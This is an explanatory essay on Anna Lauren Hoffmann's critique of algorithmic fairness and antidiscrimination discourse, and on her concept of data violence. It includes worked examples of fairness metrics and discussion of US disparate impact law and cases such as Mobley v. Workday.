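# Anna Lauren Hoffmann's critique of algorithmic fairness and her concept of data violence

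## Who is Anna Lauren Hoffmann, and what is she responding to?

Anna Lauren Hoffmann is a scholar of data ethics at the University of Washington Information School. She criticizes algorithmic fairness, the research that defines, measures and reduces unjust differences in how automated systems treat people or groups. In *Where fairness fails* (2019), she argues that the field has taken over known weaknesses of antidiscrimination discourse, a way of arguing, drawn from United States civil rights law, that treats injustice as wrongful unequal treatment to identify and correct. In *Terms of Inclusion*, which the journal *New Media & Society* published online in 2020 and in print in 2021, she argues that efforts to make technology more inclusive can entrench the harms they are meant to fix.

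Both arguments grew out of her earlier work on what a just society owes people besides a fair share of goods. She first examined this question using the example of Google's scanned library books.

### From Rawls to data ethics

Hoffmann came to algorithmic fairness through library and information studies, while most people in the field come from computer science or law. Her University of Washington iSchool profile lists a degree in English from the University of Minnesota (2005), then a master's in library and information science (2009) and a doctorate in information studies (2014), both from the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. She was a postdoctoral scholar at UC Berkeley's School of Information before she moved to Washington. Her current rank is unclear, since the profile lists her as "Assistant Professor" and the Center for Applied Transgender Studies' *Our Fellows* lists her as "Associate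 Professor". She co-founded and co-directs the iSchool's AfterLab, a research group whose members, according to the school's magazine iNews (2021), include the archives scholar Marika Cifor and Megan Finn, who studies information in crises.

Hoffmann started from the work of the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would occupy in it. He focused on the "basic structure", the main institutions that shape people's lives from birth, and judged those institutions largely by how they distribute "primary goods", the things anyone needs whatever else they want. These include rights, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. Rawls thought self-respect was perhaps the most important good of all. He defined it as a person's sense that their plans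 are worth carrying out and their confidence that they can carry them out. A government can maintain, or fail to maintain, the conditions in which people develop self-respect, but it cannot give it to them directly.

Hoffmann's dissertation, *Google Books as Infrastructure of In/justice* (2014), applied this to Google's project to scan library collections and make them searchable. She went beyond the obvious distributive question of who gets access to the books. She examined the quality of the scans and of the metadata (the catalogue information attached to each book), whether readers could see a book's index in preview mode, and Google's idea of what makes information valuable. She argued that a standard reading of Rawls would overlook all of these, though they affect self-respect. Metadata might do so, for example, when a library offers every reader the same access to a book but files it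 under a heading that insults the people it is about, or under one where they will never find it.

She published the argument in 2016 in an article in *The Library Quarterly* on Google Books and self-respect, subtitled "Information justice beyond distributions". A book chapter of the same year, *Privacy, Intellectual Freedom, and Self-Respect* (2016), applied it to libraries that were adopting the tools and habits of social media. Hoffmann warned that uncritical adoption could further marginalise users who cannot navigate complex and opaque systems of data collection. One of the chapter's cases is #AmazonFAIL, a 2009 protest that began after Amazon removed the sales rankings from tens of thousands of books, many of them gay and lesbian titles, and so hid them from some searches. Amazon attributed the removal to a cataloguing error.

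A year later, Hoffmann (2017) made a wider claim about her field in *Beyond distributions and primary goods*, for which she reviewed more than 150 articles that used Rawls to think about information and technology. She found that most of the significant ones concerned unequal shares of informational goods and neglected the parts of Rawls that might explain the networked relationships the same technologies create. She proposed two ways to address this gap, one through Rawls's idea of the basic structure and the other through his idea of self-respect.

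A defender of the distributive approach could reply that Rawls himself listed the social bases of self-respect among the primary goods, so perhaps information scholars only need to use the whole list. Hoffmann came close to saying this in 2017, when she called the neglect of self-respect an opening for a renewed reading of Rawls and denied that it was a fatal gap. Cases involving classification are harder to answer this way, because a category is difficult to redistribute. Her author biography for the magazine Model View Culture describes an interest in how the standards and categories of information systems support self-respect for some people and hinder it for others. In 2016 she and Oliver Haimson published a paper on Facebook's rule that people use their "real" names, which had locked drag performers and transgender users, among others, out of their accounts. Giving such a user an account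 restores a good, but the injury to self-respect remains if the account must carry a name she does not live under.

### How a scoring system can disadvantage a group

By then, many of the data-driven decisions that worried people came from systems that score people using records of past cases. A lender, for example, takes ten years of loans, marks each one as repaid or not, and has a program find which features of the borrowers went with repayment. The program turns a new applicant's features into a score, and the lender approves everyone above a cutoff. None of this requires anyone to wish a group harm, or the program to have data on anyone's race or sex.

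A program can still disadvantage a group if its records hold human judgements instead of outcomes, because it learns those judgements. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program designed to match its staff's earlier choices. It matched them well and marked down women and people with non-European names. Records can also be thin. A bank that has lent little to a group will be worse at identifying that group's reliable borrowers. In a segregated city, a postcode carries much of the same information as race, so deleting the race column changes little. The choice of what to predict can also disadvantage a group. An employer who defines a good worker as one who stays five years will give lower scores to any group whose members have had more reason to leave.

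Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst set out these routes for lawyers in "Big Data's Disparate Impact" (2016), an influential article on data mining and civil rights law. Hoffmann takes from it a distinction between data mining that goes "wrong", where errors in the data lead to a discriminatory decision, and data mining that goes "right", where an accurate system reproduces existing prejudice. Better data will help with the errors but not with the reproduced prejudice, which it may make worse.

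### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Such a result can count as discrimination under United States law in two main ways. In employment, both are based on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

*Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex for which the law restricts unequal treatment. Unless the employer has an openly discriminatory rule, the worker has to prove intent. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others without adequate justification, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A North Carolina company had required diplomas or test scores that excluded Black workers at a much higher rate, and it could not show that these requirements were related to job performance.

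A disparate impact case has three steps. First, the worker shows a disparity. Federal guidelines from 1978 include a rule of thumb for this, the four-fifths rule. If a firm hires 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the women's rate is 0.6 of the men's, which is below 0.8 and so counts as evidence. The employer may then answer that the practice behind the disparity is job-related and a business necessity. The worker can still win by identifying another practice that would serve the employer as well with less disparity, but that the employer refuses to adopt.

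Barocas and Selbst thought employers could defend most data mining against disparate impact claims. Hiring models are designed to find whatever predicts good work, and the defence roughly requires employers to show that a model does predict good work, even where the correlation results from past prejudice. So in 2016 the doctrine best suited to unintended harm already looked weak against algorithms. Its enforcement has since weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, though the order didn't change the statute or stop private suits under it.

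### How discrimination became the frame for big data

Worry about computers and unfair treatment is older than this legal vocabulary. Hoffmann traces it to the 1950s and 1960s, when US agencies began to computerise their records and congressional hearings exposed the dubious methods of firms that collected credit and medical information. The results included the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a federal advisory committee on automated personal data, whose members cared most about fairness, due process and transparency. In 1985 the philosopher James Moor described reservation software that harmed some airlines by favouring others, and in 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum used that case as the starting point for a general account of bias in computer systems. Work that tied data to a particular history of discrimination came later, such as Bernard Harcourt's 2006 study of racial profiling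 and prediction in policing.

The Obama White House then officially adopted the discrimination frame. In a 2014 report on big data, it described the problem in terms of civil rights, and a 2016 report by Cecilia Muñoz, Megan Smith and DJ Patil examined systems used to decide who qualifies for credit or a job and who sees which housing advertisement. The administration saw both great promise and "unintended discriminatory consequences" in these systems, and it warned of feedback loops in which biased results become data for the next round. Barocas and Selbst were similarly hopeful, arguing that data mining should itself be one of the tools for fighting discrimination at work.

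The borrowed frame had an understandable appeal because it came with statutes, courts and a record of real victories, and it turned a vague unease into something analysts could count. Hoffmann does not dispute that algorithms can discriminate, but she is concerned with what the frame leaves out. She confines her argument to the United States.

### Three definitions of a fair decision

Computer scientists looked for fairness conditions that they could make a program satisfy. Three such conditions recur in this debate. Ŷ = 1 means that the system gives a favourable decision, such as a loan, and Y = 1 means that the person would in fact repay. A is the person's group, either *a* or *b*, and P(E | F) is the probability of E among people for whom F is true.

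*Demographic parity* requires that groups receive the favourable decision at equal rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

*Equalized odds* requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Here a false positive is a loan to someone who will default, and a false negative is a refusal to someone who would have repaid:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for both y = 0 and y = 1

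*Equal opportunity* keeps only the half of that condition that concerns people who would repay. Their approval rate is the true positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 60 in group *a* and 30 in group *b* would repay. Each row below shows a set of approvals that satisfies the rule on the left but neither of the stricter or rival conditions.

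| Rule satisfied | Group *a*: repayers approved | Group *a*: defaulters approved | Group *b*: repayers approved | Group *b*: defaulters approved | Overall approval, *a* and *b* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | 48 of 60 (80%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 23 of 70 (33%) | 50% and 50% |
| Equalized odds | 48 of 60 (80%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | 52% and 31% |
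| Equal opportunity | 48 of 60 (80%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 52% and 45% |

The lender who satisfies equalized odds has the same error rates in both groups but still approves *b* at 0.6 of the rate for *a*, which would fail the four-fifths test. For any lender, a group's approval rate equals its false positive rate plus its share of repayers times the gap between the true and false positive rates. If the error rates match and the shares of repayers differ, the approval rates can match only when that gap is zero, so that the lender approves defaulters as readily as repayers. Somebody therefore has to choose between the rules on grounds other than mathematics.

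The choice had public stakes by 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. These unequal rates violate equalized odds, though a "positive" here is bad news for the person who gets it.

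Hoffmann uses one of these names differently. Her 2019 paper describes equal opportunity as parity in both false positive and false negative rates. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, who introduced the two terms in 2016, call that equalized odds; their equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. She also associates demographic parity with treating like cases alike, which is a poor fit, since in the table demographic parity has the lender approve a third of the defaulters in one group and a twentieth in the other. Neither point weakens her case much, because she objects to what such rules have in common. Each requires people to be sorted into labelled groups and a decision that counts as a benefit or a burden. Equalized odds and equal opportunity also require a trustworthy record of who "really" repaid or reoffended. If that record comes from skewed policing, for example,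 equal error rates will preserve the skew.

### The main works, in order

Hoffmann was giving talks on "data violence" by 2016. Her principal publications on data and justice since then are these:

- 2018: "Data Violence and How Bad Engineering Choices Can Damage Society", an essay on the website Medium.
- 2019: "Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer", a conference paper with Daniel Greene and Luke Stark on the movement for ethical AI.
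- 2019: "Where fairness fails", in *Information, Communication & Society*.
- 2019: the "Feminist Data Manifest-No", a joint declaration with nine co-authors.
- 2020: "Terms of Inclusion", online in *New Media & Society* and in print the next year; also in 2020, a talk at Columbia University, *The Discursive Bases of Data Violence*.
- 2021: "Even when you are a solution you are a problem", on feminist data ethics, in *Global Perspectives*.
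- 2025: "What Do We Learn About AI If We Ask a Lesbian Feminist?", with Marika Cifor, in *Signs*.

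## Why does she say fairness modelled on antidiscrimination law falls short?

In *Where fairness fails*, Hoffmann draws on three existing scholarly criticisms of antidiscrimination law and liberal ideas of justice. The law focuses on identifying a culprit. It considers one protected attribute at a time, and mostly focuses on the people who are disadvantaged. It also recognises few harms besides the loss of rights, opportunities and resources. She argues that engineers who take the same approach can correct the unfairness they set out to measure and still leave in place the hierarchy that advantages some people and disadvantages others.

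### From bad actors to bad data

The legal scholar Alan Freeman criticised antidiscrimination law's focus on culprits in 1978, when he asked why the law had done so little to change the conditions in which Black Americans lived. He pointed to two requirements in Supreme Court doctrine. *Fault* limits the law to blameworthy individuals who break a norm that everyone else supposedly keeps. *Causation* requires victims to link their injury to what those individuals did, even if winning in court would make no difference unless other conditions changed too. Suppose a court orders a landlord to stop refusing Black tenants. The order does not help a family that cannot afford his rent because its members went to worse schools and employers turned them away, and the case does not cover the schools or the employers.

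Hoffmann sees the same search for a discrete source in work on algorithms. Sometimes commentators blame a bad system on the "blind spots" of its engineers, and companies respond with unconscious-bias training, which she mocks for treating prejudice as an outside infection that a few seminars can cure. More careful researchers blame nobody and explain that old prejudices reach the program through its training data. She grants that this is different, but thinks "bad data" has simply replaced the bad actor. Researchers still set aside whatever they cannot trace to a defective component as someone else's problem or an unfortunate fact of history.

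But people usually have to trace a harm to a component before they can repair it. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted medical costs, and since less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it rated them as needing less help. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to have it predict a mix of health and cost, the disparity fell by 84%. Fixing that one fault brought a large gain, but it didn't address why the health system spends less on Black patients, which is the kind of condition Freeman said the law leaves out. His complaint therefore identifies a limit of audits, but is a poor reason to skip them.

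It also fits some parts of the law better than others. Disparate impact doctrine has never required fault, and Freeman knew *Griggs* and read the Court's later decisions as a retreat from it. But even in a disparate impact case, the worker normally has to identify a discrete cause, the particular practice that produced the disparity.

### Subgroups and the basement

Legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality in 1989 to describe how law and institutions that consider one attribute at a time fail people subordinated along several. One of her cases was *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976). The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and when it later laid off workers by seniority, all the Black women it had hired after 1970 lost their jobs. Five Black women sued, but the court refused to let them bring a claim specifically as Black women. It found no sex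 discrimination because the company had been hiring women for years, although those women were white. It told the plaintiffs to pursue their race discrimination claim in a separate suit.

Crenshaw pictured the result as a basement that holds everyone whom society disadvantages by race, sex, class, age or disability. They stand on one another's shoulders, with people disadvantaged in every way at the bottom and people disadvantaged in only one way at the top, their heads against the ceiling. The law opens a hatch in that ceiling, but generally only those right beneath it can climb through, because they would already be upstairs if not for a single disadvantage.

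Software can fail in the same way. Michael Kearns and colleagues imagined a program that approves only Black men and white women. If equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women apply, the program approves half the applicants of each race and half of each sex. It therefore passes separate tests for race and sex, even though it approves no Black women. Kearns and colleagues called this "fairness gerrymandering" and proposed methods for checking a very large number of combined subgroups.

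Hoffmann calls combining variables an improvement that still falls short of intersectionality, which for her is about how institutions create and rank social categories. Checking which disadvantages result from combinations of variables takes the categories as given. Kong (2022), in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, develops the objection with the example of an airport scanner. The operator must press a "male" or "female" button before each scan, and Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary design scholar, describes setting off the alarm whichever button the operator presses. An auditor cannot equalize false alarms for nonbinary travellers because the system has no category for them.

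Splitting groups by 30 yes-or-no attributes also produces 2³⁰ subgroups, more than a billion, most of which would contain nobody. Kearns and colleagues therefore check only subgroups large enough for reliable statistics. Kong objects that this drops people who are scarce in the data because of oppression, and so brings back the arbitrary choice of groups that the method was meant to remove. But if a program wrongly refuses two members of a subgroup of ten, the auditor can hardly tell whether its true error rate is 5% or 50%. Himmelreich and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, treat such small groups as a moral problem as well as a statistical one.

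Hoffmann's other test case is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified a person's gender from a photograph. They tested the programs on 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, which they had labelled by gender and skin type. The programs misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.7% to 12.0% of darker-skinned men, 1.7% to 7.1% of lighter-skinned women and less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. An audit by gender or skin type alone would have hidden much of this disparity.

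Hoffmann rates Buolamwini and Gebru's study above the work of Kearns and colleagues because it at least "begin[s] to gesture" at how a system's own labels help to produce group differences. She objects to its stated aim of better representing different faces in datasets and evaluations. If a police force uses face analysis to monitor protests, a more accurate program will monitor Black women more accurately. She acknowledges that both researchers have raised this kind of concern elsewhere, so her criticism is about what an accuracy audit can establish, and she is right on that point.

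Since *DeGraffenreid*, two federal appeals courts have accepted, in 1980 and 1994, that an employer can discriminate against a combination of race and sex even if it treats each race and each sex well on average. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish selection rates for combinations of sex and race. Rules like these would have exposed the discrimination at General Motors, but they still address only how some people are disadvantaged, not how others are advantaged.

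Hoffmann also wants scholars to examine how systems produce advantage. She notes that Friedman and Nissenbaum began with software that *favoured* certain airlines but then wrote mostly about disadvantage. Stevens, Hoffmann and Florini (2021), in *The unremarked optimum*, study advantage in the history of databases. They argue that influential technical works of the 1970s treated whiteness as an ideal so normal that nobody needed to mention it. They also point to Woody Bledsoe, a pioneer of facial recognition, whose models in the 1960s sorted people into white and not white. Such texts are good evidence of what their authors took for granted, but showing that the databases built on those designs harmed people would require evidence about the databases themselves.

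A disparity between two groups measures one group's advantage as much as the other's disadvantage, but people can measure it without questioning the standard that produces it. For example, a hiring program that rewards an unbroken work history favours people who have never been seriously ill or cared for a relative. An auditor can report the gap between these applicants and others without anyone asking why an unbroken history should count as merit.

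### Harms that are not a smaller share

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in 1990 that theories of justice focus too much on who gets how much, and neglect who has the power to decide and the norms that mark some people as normal and others as deviant. Hoffmann illustrates this with buildings. Two people can have the same right to enter a courthouse, but if the only way in is a staircase, the architect has assumed that visitors can climb stairs. What disabled people can do also depends on whether someone maintains the ramps and what others think of the people who use them.

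Hoffmann's main example from computing is Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), which describes how a Google search for "black girls" returned pornography. Nobody had applied for anything or been refused, so there was no decision whose error rates an engineer could equalize. This is a representational harm, which comes from depicting or classifying people as inferior, deviant or nonexistent, whether or not they lose a distributive good. Hoffmann argues that one can repay lost money or restore a violated right, but that apologies, small technical changes and even compensation "ring hollow" after an attack on someone's dignity.

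The staircase is an awkward example for her to use, because antidiscrimination law does deal with staircases. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires new public buildings to be accessible and employers to adjust jobs to workers. Harassment law lets employees sue over a degrading workplace even when they have lost no pay. So US law can address background norms and dignity when legislators and courts want it to, but it does so in particular settings, such as workplaces and buildings, which are very different from a page of search results.

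Hoffmann also argues that if equal rights and opportunities were enough, disadvantaged people would have seen clear gains by now, yet mass incarceration persists and racial wealth gaps keep growing. These trends don't show what would have happened without the law. The economists John Donohue and James Heckman concluded in 1991 that federal civil rights policy was the major contributor to the lasting improvement in Black Americans' economic status that began in 1965. Their conclusion is compatible with Hoffmann's claim, since she accepts that rights and opportunities can help oppressed people and belong in future solutions, and denies only that they are enough.

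### Wrongful refusals after appeal

Hoffmann remarks in passing that equal error rates can hide unequal consequences, since a better-off person is more likely to have the time and money to contest a wrong decision. An invented example shows how much of her critique better measurement could address. A benefits agency uses a program to flag fraudulent claims and refuses every flagged claim, so a false positive means that the agency refuses an honest claimant.

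| | Group *a* | Group *b* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Successful on appeal | 60 | 20 |
| Still wrongly refused | 40 (4%) | 80 (8%) |

The program has equal false positive rates for both groups, but the whole procedure, including appeals, leaves honest members of group *b* without their benefits twice as often as honest members of the other group. An auditor who measures outcomes after appeal will see this, and the agency can respond by paying for advisers or reviewing every refusal without waiting for an appeal. Mathematical measures of fairness can be applied to these later outcomes, so part of Hoffmann's objection is to measuring too early.

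The auditor needs to know who was honest. If the agency learns of its mistakes only when an appeal succeeds, it will record 60 errors against group *a* and 20 against group *b*, and conclude that the program treats *b* better.

Now suppose the agency fixes both problems and exactly 40 people in each group are still wrongly refused. The 60 in each group who won still spent weeks without money while accused of fraud. Nobody has asked why claimants must prove their innocence, or who decided that this agency should look for fraud rather than for eligible people who never applied. These questions about power and standing are the part of her objection that remains.

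### What critics would put in its place

Hoffmann ends by suggesting that research should study the institutions around a system, study advantage as well as disadvantage, and stop treating algorithms as mere inputs to decisions about goods. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, cites her critique and tries to turn such thinking into a procedure. His best argument concerns a hypothetical pretrial program that predicts without error who will reoffend. Because its error rates are zero for everyone, it satisfies equalized odds. But if poverty and discrimination have left Black defendants with a higher rate of reoffending, judges who follow the program will still jail a larger share of them before trial. Improving the program can't change this, because its predictions are already free of errors.

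Green calls the usual approach "formal" fairness because it examines one decision in isolation. He proposes "substantive" fairness, which also addresses what happens before and after the decision. Governments could reduce the disparity in risk beforehand through education, welfare and housing, or by repealing laws that criminalised minorities' behaviour. They could also make a high-risk score less damaging, for instance by offering support instead of jail. He reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in recidivism. Algorithms could still help, for instance by clearing old criminal records. He would still use formal methods for decisions that neither reflect nor worsen a social hierarchy.

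Green's approach answers the complaint that Hoffmann offers nothing to build, but it is slow. He admits that his questions are politically contested and do not amount to a precise roadmap. Judges have cases to decide before the upstream reforms are made, so someone still has to choose a threshold, and the formal definitions are what we have for comparing thresholds. Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025) have since tried to combine Green's approach with the intersectional one in *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*.

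Kong would change the target. She imagines a philosophy department with 30 white men and 3 Black women among its applicants. Under parity, an admission rate of about a third would admit ten of the men and one of the women. That would reproduce a discipline with almost no Black women, so she would have the program admit two or all three. Jenny L. Davis and Apryl A. Williams, in *The Injustice of Fairness* (2026), likewise argue that fairness keeps failing and should be replaced by "algorithmic reparation", which centers on repair and redress. In an earlier article on the idea, they included getting rid of some systems. Reparation can account for history in a way that parity cannot, but it also requires someone to decide who is owed what, and how much of it a given lender or university should provide.

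It also faces a legal obstacle in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023, a year after Kong's paper, and an employer who simply raised one racial group's scores would risk a disparate treatment suit. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (*California Law Review*, 2022), Pauline Kim argues that many engineers are wrong to conclude that they may not consider race at all. Designers make many choices when they build a model, and several models may predict equally well but rank individuals differently. No single model is "correct", so a white applicant cannot claim to have been entitled to the ranking that a less careful design would have produced. In Kim's view, designers who collect data on race, repair unrepresentative records or redefine what the program predicts are not discriminating against anyone, so they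 do not need to defend these steps as affirmative action. She thinks some other strategies are probably unlawful, and that the legality of using race at the moment of prediction is often uncertain.

Kim's argument weakens any claim that antidiscrimination law *prevents* structural repair. The health program, for instance, was corrected by changing what it predicted. But Kim describes what the law permits designers to do, and unwilling designers can ignore all the options she lists. Hoffmann's complaint is about what the law and the field lead people to look for.

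### Is a limited law still worth defending?

When Hoffmann wrote in 2019, a critic could take disparate impact law for granted and ask for more. The federal government has since turned against it. President Trump's order of April 2025, quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the Justice Department removed this liability from its rules for recipients of federal money without taking public comment. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that in June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel challenged the constitutionality of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) longstanding reading of Title VII, the statute the agency enforces.

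By July the commission also planned to rescind its Uniform Guidelines, the 1978 document that contains the four-fifths rule. The law firm Ogletree Deakins advised employers that state agencies and private plaintiffs can still enforce the disparate-impact provisions that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991.

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main test of what private plaintiffs can do against an algorithm. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's recruiting software and got none of them. In 2023 he sued the software company, though most plaintiffs would have sued an employer. The EEOC supported him early on, citing guidance on algorithms that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In 2025 the court let him invite other applicants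 to join a nationwide collective action over age discrimination. Workday said in its filings that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its system in the relevant period, as Labor & Employment Law Insights noted.

Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact, and two appeals courts elsewhere agree, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Judge Rita Lin disagreed, and on July 6, 2026 the court refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Law360's case page for *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Two weeks earlier, she had allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their employment history. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she dismissed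 a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated. Workday calls the allegations false and says its tools look only at qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

Parts of the case seem to illustrate Hoffmann's paper. Mobley alleges discrimination by race, age and disability, but the nationwide collective covers only age, so an older Black applicant joins it simply as an older applicant. The parties have spent three years litigating who may sue whom, and under which statute. But the claim about employment gaps counts against Hoffmann's argument, because it would have a court use an ordinary antidiscrimination statute to examine the ideal of the uninterrupted career, a background norm of the kind she says the law overlooks.

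Hoffmann wavers on how serious the limits of antidiscrimination discourse are. Early in the paper she calls them "perhaps fatal", but at the end she denies that they are "absolute or impossible to overcome" or that she is offering a fatal diagnosis. Her argument covers only the United States and may not apply to countries whose equality law has developed differently. The milder version is better supported, and it gives no reason to welcome the federal retreat from disparate impact. Hoffmann objects that antidiscrimination law changes too little, whereas the administration objects that disparate impact makes employers pay too much attention to race. Without the doctrine, a rejected applicant would usually have to prove that somebody intended the result, and when the decision came from a program trained on old records, there may be no such person.

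## What is data violence, and how could inclusion contribute to it?

"Data violence" is Hoffmann's name for harms that a fairness test misses. In the UW iSchool list of her talks, the term first appears in the title of a 2016 talk at a privacy conference at McGill University in Montreal.

Hoffmann's early account of data violence was close to her work on Rawls. In the abstract for a keynote at ERL 2017, a library conference in Austin, Texas, she discussed "data doubles", the versions of people that algorithms assemble from their digital records. She thought these could be sites of violence when they conflict with how people understand themselves, because they can deprive someone of the social bases of self-respect. Her 2018 essay on Medium focused on engineers. NHSEB's *Data Violence*, a discussion case for an American high school ethics competition, quotes her warning from the essay that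 coding choices can "implicitly and explicitly lead to harmful or even fatal outcomes".

*Terms of Inclusion* (Hoffmann, 2020) defines data violence as the "material, symbolic, and other violences inflicted by and through data technologies and their purveyors". "By and through" covers both what a system does to people and what people do with it. The purveyors are the companies and agencies that supply the technologies.

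### From the census to the body scanner

Hoffmann built the term on *administrative violence*, the legal scholar Dean Spade's name for the harm that administrative systems do through their categories and procedures. Many of Spade's examples concern transgender people. For instance, a homeless shelter that assigns beds by the sex on people's identity papers will put a trans woman among men if another agency has refused to change her papers. This can happen without anyone at the shelter wishing her harm. Spade also argues that such systems help create the categories they appear only to record. He writes mainly about the state. Hoffmann extends his account to private companies because officials use the data those companies hold, so the boundary between state and company matters little.

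Hoffmann's gravest cases are historical. US officials took special censuses of the Choctaw, Creek and Eastern Cherokee before forcing them west of the Mississippi. In 1942, when the army forced more than 110,000 Japanese Americans from their West Coast homes into camps, the Census Bureau supplied tables showing how many lived in each small area, based on answers people had given in the ordinary 1940 census. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson, on whose research Hoffmann relies, later found that in 1943 the bureau also gave the Treasury names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

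The airport scanner that flags transgender and nonbinary travellers is a much milder case. The harm is partly symbolic, because the display marks an ordinary body as an anomaly, and partly material, because an officer then searches the traveller by hand.

At about the same time, the artist and researcher Mimi Onuoha proposed a narrower term, "algorithmic violence", for the violence that an algorithm or automated decision system inflicts "by preventing people from meeting their basic needs" (Onuoha, 2017, *On Algorithmic Violence*). Hoffmann's term covers a program that wrongly cuts off someone's food aid, the census tables of 1942, and a dating app whose gender menu leaves somebody out. Onuoha's term would cover the food aid program but not the census tables, because army officers made the decisions themselves, and it would cover the dating app only if dating is a basic need.

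### How violence comes to seem normal

Hoffmann thinks research on such cases tends to trace how bad inputs become harmful outputs, and pays less attention to why people tolerate the systems. Part of her answer is *discursive violence*, ways of speaking and thinking that make other violence seem normal and so weaken resistance to it.

Hoffmann models her account on the work of Cynthia Enloe, a political scientist who studies militarization. In *Maneuvers* (2000), Enloe considers a can of soup with pasta in the shape of Star Wars satellites. A parent who buys the soup hurts nobody, but through many such choices a society comes to depend on military ideas and find them natural, until it is hard to say where peace stops and preparation for war starts. Hoffmann sees "datafication", the habit of treating life as something to count and score, spreading in the same way. She also borrows from the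 Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung, who wrote in 1990 that culture can make other violence "look, even feel, right—or at least not wrong". Galtung's examples included religion, ideology and language, to which Hoffmann proposes adding the technology industry's talk of inclusion.

### What Tinder's new gender options left alone

In 2016 the dating app Tinder gave users a much wider choice of genders, after reports that other users were harassing transgender people and targeting them for exclusion. It advertised the change with trans activists and performers and the hashtag #AllTypesAllSwipes. Hoffmann's case against inclusion consists of four complaints about this change, which most people would call a modest improvement.

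Tinder apologized for not having had "the right tools to serve our diverse community" and presented the new menu as the right tools. In an apology like this, a company admits that its product has hurt people but assumes that a better version of the product will fix the problem. Tinder did not address whether it should sort people by gender at all.

The menu also meant that transgender users had to decide how to label themselves and how visible to be, and to manage their own safety through the settings. Hoffmann grants that finer controls can reduce harm to individuals, but she objects that the company has made users responsible for their own security when it should be accountable to them.

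Tinder's own staff made the repair, and the company took the credit. Treating a social problem as a design flaw makes the people who can change the design the relevant experts, and most of them work for the firm that caused the problem. The firm also gets good press, more detailed data about its users and perhaps less pressure from regulators.

Tinder also kept the power to decide who is recognisable. A user has to become a "type" before anyone can swipe on her, and the company still controls the list of types, however long it gets. If she dislikes the terms, she can leave. Hoffmann calls this an implicit threat and finds it perverse that the people being threatened are supposed to celebrate.

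Even if all of this is right, it shows only that the menu left Tinder's power unchanged, as most product updates do. For inclusion to be a form of violence in Hoffmann's sense, it must also make people resist less than they otherwise would, and the Tinder case provides no evidence about whether it did.

### More accurate for whom?

Her other main case, facial recognition, is more serious. After *Gender Shades* exposed the error rates for darker-skinned women in 2018, Microsoft announced that its software had become much better at recognising gender across skin tones, and IBM promised researchers a dataset of faces equally distributed by skin tone, gender and age. Both companies treated inaccuracy as the harm and left their own engineers to fix it, and Microsoft's software still classified everyone as male or female. During the 2019 Academy Awards, IBM ran a television advertisement urging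 the industry to "champion data rights as human rights". Hoffmann points out that IBM had sold data-processing products to the Nazi regime.

Hoffmann's complaint about shifting responsibility to users fits apps far better than surveillance, because someone walking past a police camera has no settings to adjust.

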